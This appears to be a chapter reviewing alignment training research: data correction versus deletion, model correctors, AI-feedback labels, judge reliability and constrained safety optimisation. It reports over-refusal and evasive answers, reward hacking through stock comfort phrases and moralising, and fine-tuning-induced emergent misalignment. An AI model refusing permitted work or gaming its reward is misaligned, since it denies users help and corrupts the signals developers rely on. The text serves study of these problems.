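A developer who finds harmful answers in training data can delete those examples or correct them. Epifano (2026) compared the two approaches in *Correct, Don't Delete*. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. After this training, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, an effect called emergent misalignment. He then picked a random quarter of the bad examples and either deleted them or had another model write correct answers to the same questions.

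| Change to the bad medical examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 14.1% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. Correction also beat deletion on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and on bad financial advice. It taught the model something useful, too. Answers to new medical questions scored 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale after correcting a quarter of the examples than after deleting them.

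The benefit seems to come from the corrected content. When Epifano reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept their advice, misalignment didn't fall. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical questions reduced misalignment to 23.1%, so good answers on the same subject provided part of the benefit. The rest apparently came from correcting the answers to the original questions.

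Epifano's experiment indirectly supports keeping the red-team prompt and replacing the answer, as Constitutional AI does. Most of the bad answers stayed in his training data, whereas Constitutional AI doesn't train on the drafts. His medical questions also had good, substantive answers, while the best reply to a request for help with theft is mostly a refusal. The experiment doesn't show how well refusals would work as corrections.

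In another experiment relevant to the choice of principles, Epifano used unrelated prompts and told the rewriting model either to write a plain correction or to act as a careful assistant that avoids harm. The extra safety instruction had no measurable benefit. The content of the new answer may matter more than how strongly the prompt stresses safety.

### Models trained to correct other models

If a model is poor at revising its own drafts, another model can do the job. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, to correct the answers of other models. Their training data contained questions, original answers from various open models, and corrected answers written by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators. If an original answer was already good, they kept it. The training objective was

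loss = −log P(corrected answer | question, original answer)

Unlike the SL-CAI model, the corrector is given the original answer during both training and use. It can therefore copy what is good and change the rest, which takes less ability than answering from scratch. To encourage this, Ji and colleagues trained the corrector first to copy answers unchanged and then to edit them. The copying stage improved the final results.

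The table compares how much the 7-billion-parameter corrector and self-revision each improved on the original answers. In self-revision, each model revised its own answers using Constitutional AI's prompts.

| Model that wrote the answer | Helpfulness: self-revision | Helpfulness: corrector | Harmlessness: self-revision | Harmlessness: corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0% | +17.5% | +9.7% | +26.9% |
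| Alpaca2-7B | +20.0% | +36.6% | +24.1% | +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | +5.0% | +15.4% | +7.7% | +9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5% | +17.8% | +27.4% | +19.5% |

The corrector did better than self-revision in six of the eight comparisons. Its largest advantage in harmlessness was on Alpaca2-7B, which has no safety training and is the closest of the four to a helpful-only model. Self-revision worked better for the harmlessness of Llama2-13B-Chat, which already had thorough safety training, and for the helpfulness of GPT-4. A weak model with little safety training therefore seems to gain most from an outside corrector. However, some of the corrector's skill comes from much larger models, which wrote many of the corrections it was trained on.

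Ji and colleagues also used correctors to produce training data, which brings the method closer to Constitutional AI. Over three rounds, they corrected Alpaca2-7B's answers and trained it to prefer the corrected versions. The model became safer and more helpful, whereas ordinary repeated training on preference data made it more helpful but left its responses unsafe.

In *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a corrector rewrites each sentence before the main model continues, so each round adds a sentence to the answer. Both helpfulness and harmlessness generally improved in early rounds. After that, harmlessness kept rising while helpfulness began to fall, which Lou and colleagues attribute to answers becoming too long. Anthropic's scores over four revisions in Constitutional AI show a similar pattern, but the cause is different because each of those revisions rewrites the whole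 response.

Newer models may need less special training to make corrections. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) added separate correctors for six types of harm, including violence, profanity and social bias, to IBM's Granite 3.3 models. A router identifies the harm in a response and activates the matching corrector. Even on the 2-billion-parameter model, the router outperformed most of the larger models tested. But ordinary Granite models, prompted to remove the harm, corrected responses about as well as the specially trained versions.

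The training data may have limited the correctors. Campbell and colleagues took pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt from existing datasets and used the safe answer as the correction. In many pairs the safe answer was not a revision of the unsafe one, so the correctors had few examples of how to keep the useful parts of a draft. The judges also compared answers only on the harm in question, so they could have preferred a safe correction that no longer addressed the user's request.

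## Reinforcement learning with AI feedback

SL-CAI learned by imitating rewritten responses. In the next stage, it writes its own responses and learns from their scores. The procedure is the same as RLHF, except that a language model called the feedback model replaces crowdworkers in judging which response is less harmful, while people still judge helpfulness.

### How the feedback model compares responses

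SL-CAI writes two responses to each red-team prompt. The feedback model, usually a pretrained model, then gets a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a principle and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B). It doesn't have to write an explanation. Bai and colleagues take the probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" coming next in the text and scale them to add up to 100%.

This stage has its own list of 16 principles, each an instruction for choosing between responses. One is to choose the response that is more like what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Three favor responses that are helpful as well as harmless, three discourage responses that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending, and none mentions evasiveness.

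Each pair of responses gets one principle, drawn at random. If 12 of the 16 principles favour a certain kind of response, that kind will be preferred in about three-quarters of many similar pairs, so the preference model learns a moderate preference for it. The researchers judged informally that drawing principles at random made the preference model notably more robust than using one principle throughout.

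The feedback model has to choose one of the two responses, even if both are harmful. In one worked example the researchers wrote for it, a user asks about date-rape drugs, and both responses name drugs and describe how to give them. The sample reasoning is that both responses are bad, but the one that mentions that the practice is illegal is better. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the responses crowdworkers preferred were often harmful too. The problem is probably smaller here because SL-CAI's responses are usually safer.

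### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Suppose the feedback model gives "(A)" a probability of 42%, "(B)" 28%, and other text the remaining 30%. Scaling the probabilities of A and B to sum to 100% gives A 60% and B 40%. A soft label keeps these numbers, while a hard label assigns 100% to A.

The preference model gives each response a score, and the gap between the scores determines p, the predicted probability that A is better. If the label for A is q, the usual training loss is

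loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by log(q / (1 − q)).

| Label for A | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 98% | 3.89 |
| 100% | No limit |

With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the preference model scores A further above the other response, even though the feedback model only slightly preferred A. If the feedback model prefers the same kind of response with 60% confidence in ten similar pairs, hard labels train the preference model to predict that this kind always wins, while soft labels train it to predict a 60% chance of winning.

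Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, meaning answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

They also tried a version in which the helpful-only model reasoned step by step before choosing. The model usually stated in its reasoning which option was better, so it then gave that option a probability close to 100%, even when the choice was close. Sampling several lines of reasoning for each pair would have restored some of the uncertainty but required more computation. Instead, the researchers clamped the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%, which helped more than a range of 20% to 80%, which had helped slightly. Without clamping, RL-CAI learned to give more extreme responses.

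Clamping doesn't recover the lost information about confidence. If the probabilities after reasoning are nearly all close to 0% or 100%, clamping turns nearly all of them into labels of exactly 40% or 60%, so an obvious choice gets the same label as a close one. Clamping helps because training then does little to push the preference model's scores for two responses more than 0.41 points apart, about a tenth of the gap for a 98% label.

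Later work supports the researchers' account of how reasoning affects the probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely AI judges spread their probabilities across possible verdicts. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the average standard deviation on one benchmark fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 92 of 120 cases, using the whole distribution was more accurate than taking the most likely verdict.

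Whether reasoning improved the choice itself depended on the model. On safety questions, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.8% to 88.5% but raised the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.7% to 78.1%. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also found that reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model less sensitive to distractions such as response order and length. Neither study trained an assistant on the resulting labels, so only Anthropic's experiments support the 40% to 60% range.

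### How reliable AI labels are

Before using AI feedback, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could identify the better response in 438 pairs that researchers had already judged. They wrote 217 of these pairs for the test, including some that paired an evasive response with a harmless and helpful one. Larger models did better, and reasoning helped the larger ones significantly. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

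Recent AI judges can match people at grading how harmful a single text is. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two AI judges with three people on 80 samples, using a five-point severity scale. When they graded models' reasoning, an AI judge and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, and two people did so 80.9% of the time.

Choosing between two responses seems to be harder. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges, which agreed with the human labels in Anthropic's published comparisons only 55.1% of the time. Agreement rose to 58.2% when the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so some verdicts had depended on which response came first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same change raised agreement from 56.4% to 60.8%. An AI judge that disagrees with a human label may still be right, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed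 with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

Errors in the labels can carry over to the trained model. Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to train a small model on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. An AI judge labelled 53% of these pairs correctly. The model trained on its labels favoured the better answer in 46% of the 80 test pairs, compared with 83% when trained on human labels.

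When AI models judge safety, they may err mostly by flagging safe responses as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025) compared an AI judge with people on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe, but missed only 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. The paper attributes the false alarms to the judge mistaking sensitive topics for harmful content. A feedback model with this bias would tend to prefer responses that avoid sensitive topics, and so would reward evasiveness much as the crowdworkers did.

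*Constitution or Collapse?* gives an example in which GPT-4o compared two responses to a question about history's most effective bank robbers. One apologises for being unable to answer because the research would be too extensive. The other explains that robbery is a serious crime and that the robbers' success is no reason to celebrate them. GPT-4o, following a principle to compare the responses for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, chose the apology. Neither response contains any of these, so the principle gave it little reason to choose the one that engages with the question.

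Replacing crowdworkers with a model therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant will stop being evasive. The supervised stage may have done more to make RL-CAI non-evasive. SL-CAI had learned from revisions that were rarely evasive, so the feedback model seldom had an evasive response to choose.

### How the question affects refusals

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, tested whether the way a developer questions an AI judge affects over-refusal. They had Llama-3.3-70B label pairs of responses using two methods. In the usual method, the model read a prompt and a response and gave a verdict, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". In the other, it answered fixed questions about the topic, whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and whether the response was a refusal. Eight written rules then turned its answers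 into a verdict.

One experiment used DPO to train Gemma-4-12B-it, which already had safety training, on 443 response pairs. The pairs were the same each time, but the labels differed. Each result for a trained model is an average over five runs.

| Source of the labels | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Direct verdicts | 45.6% | 84.8% |
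| Rules, with each prompt interpreted alongside a response | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Rules, with each prompt interpreted once, on its own | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The best rule-based labels reduced needless refusals by about 5 points compared with direct verdicts, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Most of the gain came from interpreting the prompt separately from the responses. When Llama's input also included a response, its descriptions of the same prompt differed between the two responses in 291 of 481 pairs. A judge that interprets a request as more dangerous when it comes with a detailed answer may wrongly penalise that answer.

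The experiment favours the rules somewhat, because Lyu and Rahmani chose the pairs using verdicts from the rule-based method. They also detected refusals by their wording and didn't measure whether the other answers were helpful or safe.

Llama failed to answer the labelling questions for eight of the 200 prompts that people had also labelled, all from a group of 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. It refused or encouraged the user to seek support instead. This could leave gaps in the labels for some of the most sensitive subjects, but a feedback model without safety training would probably avoid the problem.

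### One preference model for both goals

Bai and colleagues collected one AI comparison for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts and mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of the data. They trained a single preference model on the mixture, so every response got one score for both qualities.

Using human feedback for helpfulness has a practical advantage, because judging helpfulness often requires checking whether an answer is correct. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that after training with basic AI feedback, a model won more comparisons in human evaluations, but the share of its responses that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. The paper attributes the drop to the AI's poor accuracy in labelling some kinds of task.

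For reinforcement learning, Anthropic's researchers added 491,142 red-team prompts and 474,300 helpfulness prompts, all written by a model, to their existing prompts, for a total of about 1.28 million. They used the same prompts to train new helpful-only and HH models for comparison.

SL-CAI generated the response pairs and was also the starting point for reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected this would help because the preference model would at first score responses similar to those it was trained on. The responses become less similar to that training data as reinforcement learning changes the assistant.

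### What RL-CAI gained

The researchers compared RL-CAI with the other models using the same Elo scores as for SL-CAI. The difference between two scores predicts how often crowdworkers will prefer one model to the other:

P(first model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((second score − first score) / 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 to winning 76%. One point on the preference model's scale equals about 174 Elo points.

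Some of the 24 versions tested are the same model saved at different points in training. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each version was in about 860 helpfulness comparisons and 680 harmlessness comparisons. Sampling alone would then give each score a standard error of roughly 12 or 13 points, so small differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI, the HH model and the helpful-only model. It also became more helpful than SL-CAI as training went on. Bai and colleagues conclude that it achieved its harmlessness "without a great cost" to helpfulness. At any level of helpfulness, it was less harmful than the models trained with human feedback. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the scores.

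The version of RL-CAI trained on labels made with reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version trained on labels made without it. If that difference is real, some trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness remained within the new method.

In sample responses, the HH model refuses to answer when a user asks why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, while RL-CAI discusses racial bias in policing, charging, sentencing and access to legal defence. The HH model also refuses to answer a harmless question about the best career path for a woman, which RL-CAI answers. The researchers report that RL-CAI was virtually never evasive.

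An independent comparison also favoured AI feedback on harmlessness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), human evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback, and 64% after supervised fine-tuning alone. In a separate test of helpful dialogue, the two kinds of feedback did about equally well. Because the study treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks, it doesn't show whether AI feedback makes it easier to combine them.

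### Whether the trade-off eased

Part of the apparent improvement comes from a change in what counted as the better response. In the April 2022 study, crowdworkers chose the less harmful response. For the December tests, Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. They believe this lowered the HH model's harmlessness scores and raised those of the helpful-only model. The gap between the two was much smaller than in April.

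To see how large the effect could be, suppose that in 40% of comparisons two models are equally harmless but one is evasive, and that they win equally often in the rest. If the workers ignore evasiveness and choose at random in the 40%, each model wins half of all comparisons. Under the new instructions, the non-evasive model wins 70%, a lead of 147 Elo points without any difference in harm.

The December harmlessness scores measure a mixture of safety and willingness to engage, so they aren't directly comparable with the April scores. The researchers had also switched crowdworkers, which could have affected the results.

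Comparing models within the December study is fairer, because they all took the same test. The HH model was still at a disadvantage, because its preference model was trained on comparisons collected under the old instructions, which probably rewarded evasive answers, while the new test penalised them. RL-CAI was better at what Anthropic now wanted, but some of its lead may have nothing to do with preventing harm. Its absolute harmfulness scores also fell during training, which is some evidence that it did become less harmful.

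The new standard is still reasonable, because user studies have generally found that people prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to plain denials, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). By this standard, RL-CAI eased the trade-off, mainly by removing refusals that reduced helpfulness without making anyone safer.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from AI feedback. RL-CAI used different harmlessness labels from the HH model, but it also started reinforcement learning from SL-CAI rather than from a pretrained model, as the HH model did. A better test would be to train another HH model from SL-CAI, using new human labels that favour thoughtful responses. If that model matched RL-CAI, the main advantages of AI feedback would be its lower cost and greater speed.

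### Overtraining

With too much reinforcement learning, RL-CAI became harsh towards users or added stock phrases of comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its responses to red-team prompts. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. These habits raised the model's score without improving its responses.

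In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. RL-CAI begins with a clear "No", an improvement on the April model's claim to have no opinion about skin colour. But RL-CAI then reassures the user at length that wondering is normal, that they are worthy exactly as they are, and that the model is there to listen.

RL-CAI's response to "Can you trust Asians?", published as an ordinary sample, is also harsh. It calls the implied stereotypes incredibly offensive, tells the user to learn about the harms of racism, and suggests therapy. The early HH models had already recommended therapy too readily, so AI feedback had not removed that tendency.

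Experiments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* help explain how overtraining happens. The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score well with one preference model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests that the assistant was exploiting mistakes specific to that model.

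The penalty for diverging from the starting model did little to prevent this. The April study set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 0.001, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. A stock phrase that raised the preference score by more than that would still increase the total reward. The December study kept the same settings.

Bai and colleagues tried to make the model less harsh by rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive responses. They also credited the variety of principles and the soft or clamped labels with improving the responses. They judged these changes by reading samples and did not measure how much each one helped.

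*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 3,200 responses to users' queries and found that most of the models it tested justified their refusals on ethical grounds, in ways that blamed the user. The finding doesn't show that AI feedback was the cause, but it suggests that explaining a refusal without accusing the user is a separate skill from avoiding evasion.

Bai and colleagues also proposed updating the preference model during training with new comparisons of the assistant's latest responses. Using AI feedback for this avoids the cost of collecting more human labels. The updates should help when the preference model scores unfamiliar responses inaccurately. But if the feedback model rates moralising or stock comfort highly, its new labels will reinforce the problem, so people would still need to check which responses it favours.

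## The trade-off as a constrained optimisation problem

Anthropic's preference model gave each response a single score for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the mix of training data determined how much helpfulness the assistant gave up for harmlessness. A constrained formulation makes this trade-off explicit. Developers score the two qualities separately, set a minimum for harmlessness, and look for the most helpful model that meets it. They can also use the formulation to work out when they lose nothing by training for helpfulness first and harmlessness second.

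### The price of safety

Let r be a response's helpfulness score and g its safety score, where a higher g is safer. The problem is

maximise E[r] − β × D_KL(model ‖ starting model), subject to E[g] ≥ b

E is the average over prompts and the model's responses, and b is the lowest acceptable average safety. The weight β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Anthropic's April 2022 study wrote as λ. In constrained problems, λ usually stands for the Lagrange multiplier, which moves the safety requirement into the reward:

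maximise E[r + λg] − β × D_KL(model ‖ starting model)

Here λ is the weight on safety relative to helpfulness. If λ is 2, one point of safety is worth two points of helpfulness. If the most helpful model already meets the minimum, the right λ is zero. Otherwise, it is normally the value at which average safety exactly equals b.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". They prove that the optimal model's average harmfulness never rises as λ rises. A developer who can estimate that average can therefore find the right λ by raising it when the model is too harmful and lowering it when the model is safer than required.

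### Solving for both at once

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains the model and adjusts λ at the same time. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness data trains a cost model. An ordinary preference model learns only which of two responses is better, so its scores have no fixed point that separates safe from unsafe. The cost model puts that point at zero, with harmful responses above it and safe ones below. Its loss for a pair of responses is

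loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁ × C₁) − log σ(s₂ × C₂)

C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response and C₂ the cost of the other. Each s is +1 if annotators marked the corresponding response unsafe and −1 if safe. The first term trains the ranking, and the other two train the sign of each cost.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. During training they alternate between updating the model and updating λ:

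log(new λ) = log(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

With α = 0.01 and λ = 1, an average harm score two points over the limit raises λ by about 2% in one step. λ keeps rising while the average is above the limit and falls once the average is below it.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, collecting new comparisons in each round. The share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. Some of the gain probably came from the new data, which included fresh red-team prompts in the second and third rounds.

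The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but made the other worse, and the moderate values, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable λ. This is slightly surprising, because in the idealised problem the right fixed λ leads to the same model as the constraint. Perhaps none of the seven values was close enough to the right one, or perhaps it helps to reduce the weight on safety during training once the model is safe enough.

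People seem to have found separate rankings easier to make. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The drawback of Safe RLHF is its complexity. It needs two scoring models and has to keep adjusting λ during reinforcement learning, which is already unstable. Two separate stages would be simpler, if they led to the same model.

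### Why two stages can equal one

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, prove that they do under certain assumptions. The proof starts from the best model for any single score f. For a given prompt,

E[f] − β × D_KL(model ‖ start) = β log Z − β × D_KL(model ‖ target)

where target = start × exp(f/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the target's probabilities add up to one. It doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the left side is highest when the last divergence is zero, which happens only when the model matches the target. The best model's probability for each response is therefore the starting probability multiplied by exp(f/β) and divided by Z.

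In joint training, f is r + λg. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

exp((r + λg)/β) = exp(r/β) × exp(λg/β)

Multiplying the starting probabilities by the first factor and rescaling gives the model trained only for helpfulness. It follows that

jointly trained model = helpfulness-trained model × exp(λg/β) / Y

where Y again makes the probabilities add up to one. A developer can train for helpfulness, stop, and then train for safety alone with a drift penalty of β/λ. In theory the two stages lose nothing. The order doesn't matter either, because multiplication gives the same result both ways.

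The second stage has to measure drift from the helpfulness-trained model. If it measured drift from the original model, the optimum would be start × exp(λg/β), which does not depend on the first stage. The proof also holds only for this form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because other penalties don't generally turn a sum of scores into a product.

The theorem better describes a pipeline that continues training the helpful-only model itself for safety than it describes Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI uses text from its helpful-only model but not the model's parameters, and its reinforcement learning stage rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together.

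### A worked example

Suppose that a model can respond to a risky request in three ways, and that β and λ are both 1.

| Response | Starting probability | r | g | After helpfulness training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 0.50 | 2 | −2 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Helpfulness training multiplies the starting probabilities by e², e and 1, which gives 3.69, 0.82 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 4.71, gives the probabilities after the first stage. Safety training then multiplies these by e⁻², e and e and rescales again.

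Joint training uses r + g, which is 0, 2 and 1 for the three responses. This gives weights of 0.50, 2.22 and 0.54, which rescale to probabilities of 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17, the same as training for helpfulness first. Training for safety first gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38 after the first stage, and the same final probabilities after the second.

Changing λ shows what a higher price buys:

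| λ | Full compliance | Safe partial answer | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 1.74 | −1.35 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 44% | 11% | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 15% | 68% | 17% | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1% | 80% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.97 |

If the developer requires an average safety of 0.54, the weight λ on safety should be 1. Average safety rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the safety scores divided by β. Once nearly all responses are safe, this variance is small, so raising λ further improves average safety very little.

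The safe partial answer stays about four times as likely as the refusal at every value of λ, because both have the same safety score. This ratio changes if raters reward evasiveness, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. If the refusal scored 2 for safety instead of 1, refusals would make up 35% of responses at λ = 1 and 64% at λ = 2. Raising λ would then mostly produce more refusals, even though a safe and more helpful answer was available.

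### The exploration problem

Now suppose the first stage uses β = 0.2, so helpfulness training changes the model much more. It multiplies the starting probabilities of full compliance, the safe partial answer and the refusal by e¹⁰, e⁵ and 1 before they are rescaled to sum to one. Full compliance rises to 99.6% of sampled responses, while the safe partial answer falls to about one in 250 and the refusal to about one in 55,000.

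The theorem still holds, so with the same β and λ = 1, safety training should raise the probability of the safe partial answer from 0.4% to 99.5%. But reinforcement learning learns only from the responses the model produces. If training samples 16 responses to the prompt, there is about a 94% chance that all of them comply fully. All 16 then get the same safety score, so training has no better response to reinforce. This exploration problem gets worse the more thoroughly the first stage trains the model to comply.

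A supervised stage largely avoids this exploration problem. The model would rarely write the revised answers unprompted, but fine-tuning on them makes safe answers common before reinforcement learning begins. If fine-tuning raised the probability of the safe partial answer to only 20%, a batch of 16 samples would include at least one such answer 97% of the time. Bai and colleagues included the stage in Constitutional AI partly to reduce the need for exploration.

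DPO avoids the problem differently, by learning from stored pairs of responses, which can include safe answers that the model in training would hardly ever write. The result then depends on how well the stored pairs cover the behaviour the developer wants.

### Experiments on Alpaca-7B

Wachi and colleagues tested the stepwise method on the same version of Alpaca-7B that Dai and colleagues used, with human rankings from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each stage used DPO and took about an hour on eight GPUs. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts.

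They used separate prompts because GPT-4, when judging both qualities on red-team prompts, tended to rate safe models as more helpful than people did. Chittepu and colleagues later found a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two dedicated scoring models.

The table shows how often each model beat the original. The λ values follow from the drift penalties in the two stages, and β is 0.1 in every stepwise row except the last.

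| Training | λ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first round | Adjusted during training | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only | – | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
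| Safety, then helpfulness | 10 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Safety, then helpfulness (β = 0.01) | 1 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

As the theory predicts, raising λ mostly made the models more harmless and less helpful. With λ at 2 or more, the stepwise models beat the first-round Safe RLHF model on both measures, although they used the same data. The lead is largest at λ = 4. Differences of a few points between rows could be noise, because the test used so few prompts.

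The fairest test of whether training order matters compares the two rows with λ = 10, where the theory predicts identical models. Their scores differ by 4.5 points for helpfulness and 1.4 for harmlessness, which is about as close as a test of this size could show them to be. This result is uncertain because the paper's results table gives two of the safety-first models the same penalty. The comparison assumes that the second label is a misprint for the setting in the paper's list that is missing from the table.

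In theory, a smaller β should push the model harder towards helpfulness, but the model in the last row became less helpful than the original Alpaca-7B. Wachi and colleagues suggest that either the model couldn't represent the optimum or DPO failed to find it, but they have no definite explanation.

The choice of algorithm also affected the results, although the theorem treats DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) as interchangeable. KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. Wachi and colleagues found that KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety worked well, scoring 72.5% for helpfulness and 78.9% for harmlessness at one setting. DPO followed by KTO for safety did poorly at every setting. In the worst case, it scored 49.8% and 45.4%, so the model was no better than the original after two hours of training.

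Helpfulness training barely reduced Alpaca-7B's harmlessness, probably because the original model already gave harmful answers about half the time. Wachi and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's comparisons, and on Pythia 6.9B. In both cases, helpfulness training greatly increased the model's harmfulness, and safety training then reversed much of that increase. Safety training also made Llama 2 slightly less helpful and Pythia slightly more helpful.

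### Where the assumptions fail

One assumption is easy to satisfy. Some possible model must meet the safety minimum with room to spare, and a model that refuses anything risky will usually do so. The others are less realistic:

- **Each stage reaches its exact optimum.** Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that a neural network may be unable to match the ideal probabilities. Anthropic's 2022 settings show how far practice can be from the theory. With a drift penalty of 0.001, one extra point of preference score would multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the optimal model would give almost nothing but the highest-scoring response. Real training stops long before that.
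- **The scores are accurate.** Wachi and colleagues' limits on how far the trained model can fall short grow exponentially with the errors in the scores and in λ, divided by β. A combined error of 0.1 multiplies part of the limit by 1.2 when β is 1, but by 7.4 when β is 0.1.
- **The developer knows the right λ.** Wachi and colleagues avoided updating it during training because measurements of a language model's behaviour are so noisy. They trained with several values instead.
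- **The starting model can produce every response.** A language model formally gives every response some probability, but the exploration problem shows that a tiny one may be useless.
- **Safety on average is enough.** In the worked example, the model meets a minimum of 0.54 while complying fully 15% of the time, because its safe responses make up for the harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this pitfall "safety compensation".

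The last problem also affects joint training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the finished model will meet even the average limit.

Joint training, which updates the model and λ together, can also make both oscillate. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem in which one variable is adjusted to raise a quantity and another to lower it. With a step size of 0.1, each update can move the pair about 0.5% further from the solution, which compounds to 12 times the original distance after 500 updates. The average over all the steps can still approach the solution, but developers release the last version of a model. Li and colleagues propose updates based on a prediction of the next step, and they prove that the last version then ends near the optimum.

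The theorem also covers only what r and g measure. Safety training can damage abilities that neither score captures, such as mathematical reasoning.

### Setting the balance after training

Trying several values of λ normally means repeating the second stage for each one. To reduce this computation, Wachi and colleagues averaged the parameters of two finished models, the helpfulness-only model and the stepwise model trained at λ = 10. With 75% of the weight on the stepwise model, the merged model scored 76.4% for helpfulness and 76.8% for harmlessness. That was 13.7 points higher on helpfulness and 2.5 points lower on harmlessness than the λ = 10 model alone.

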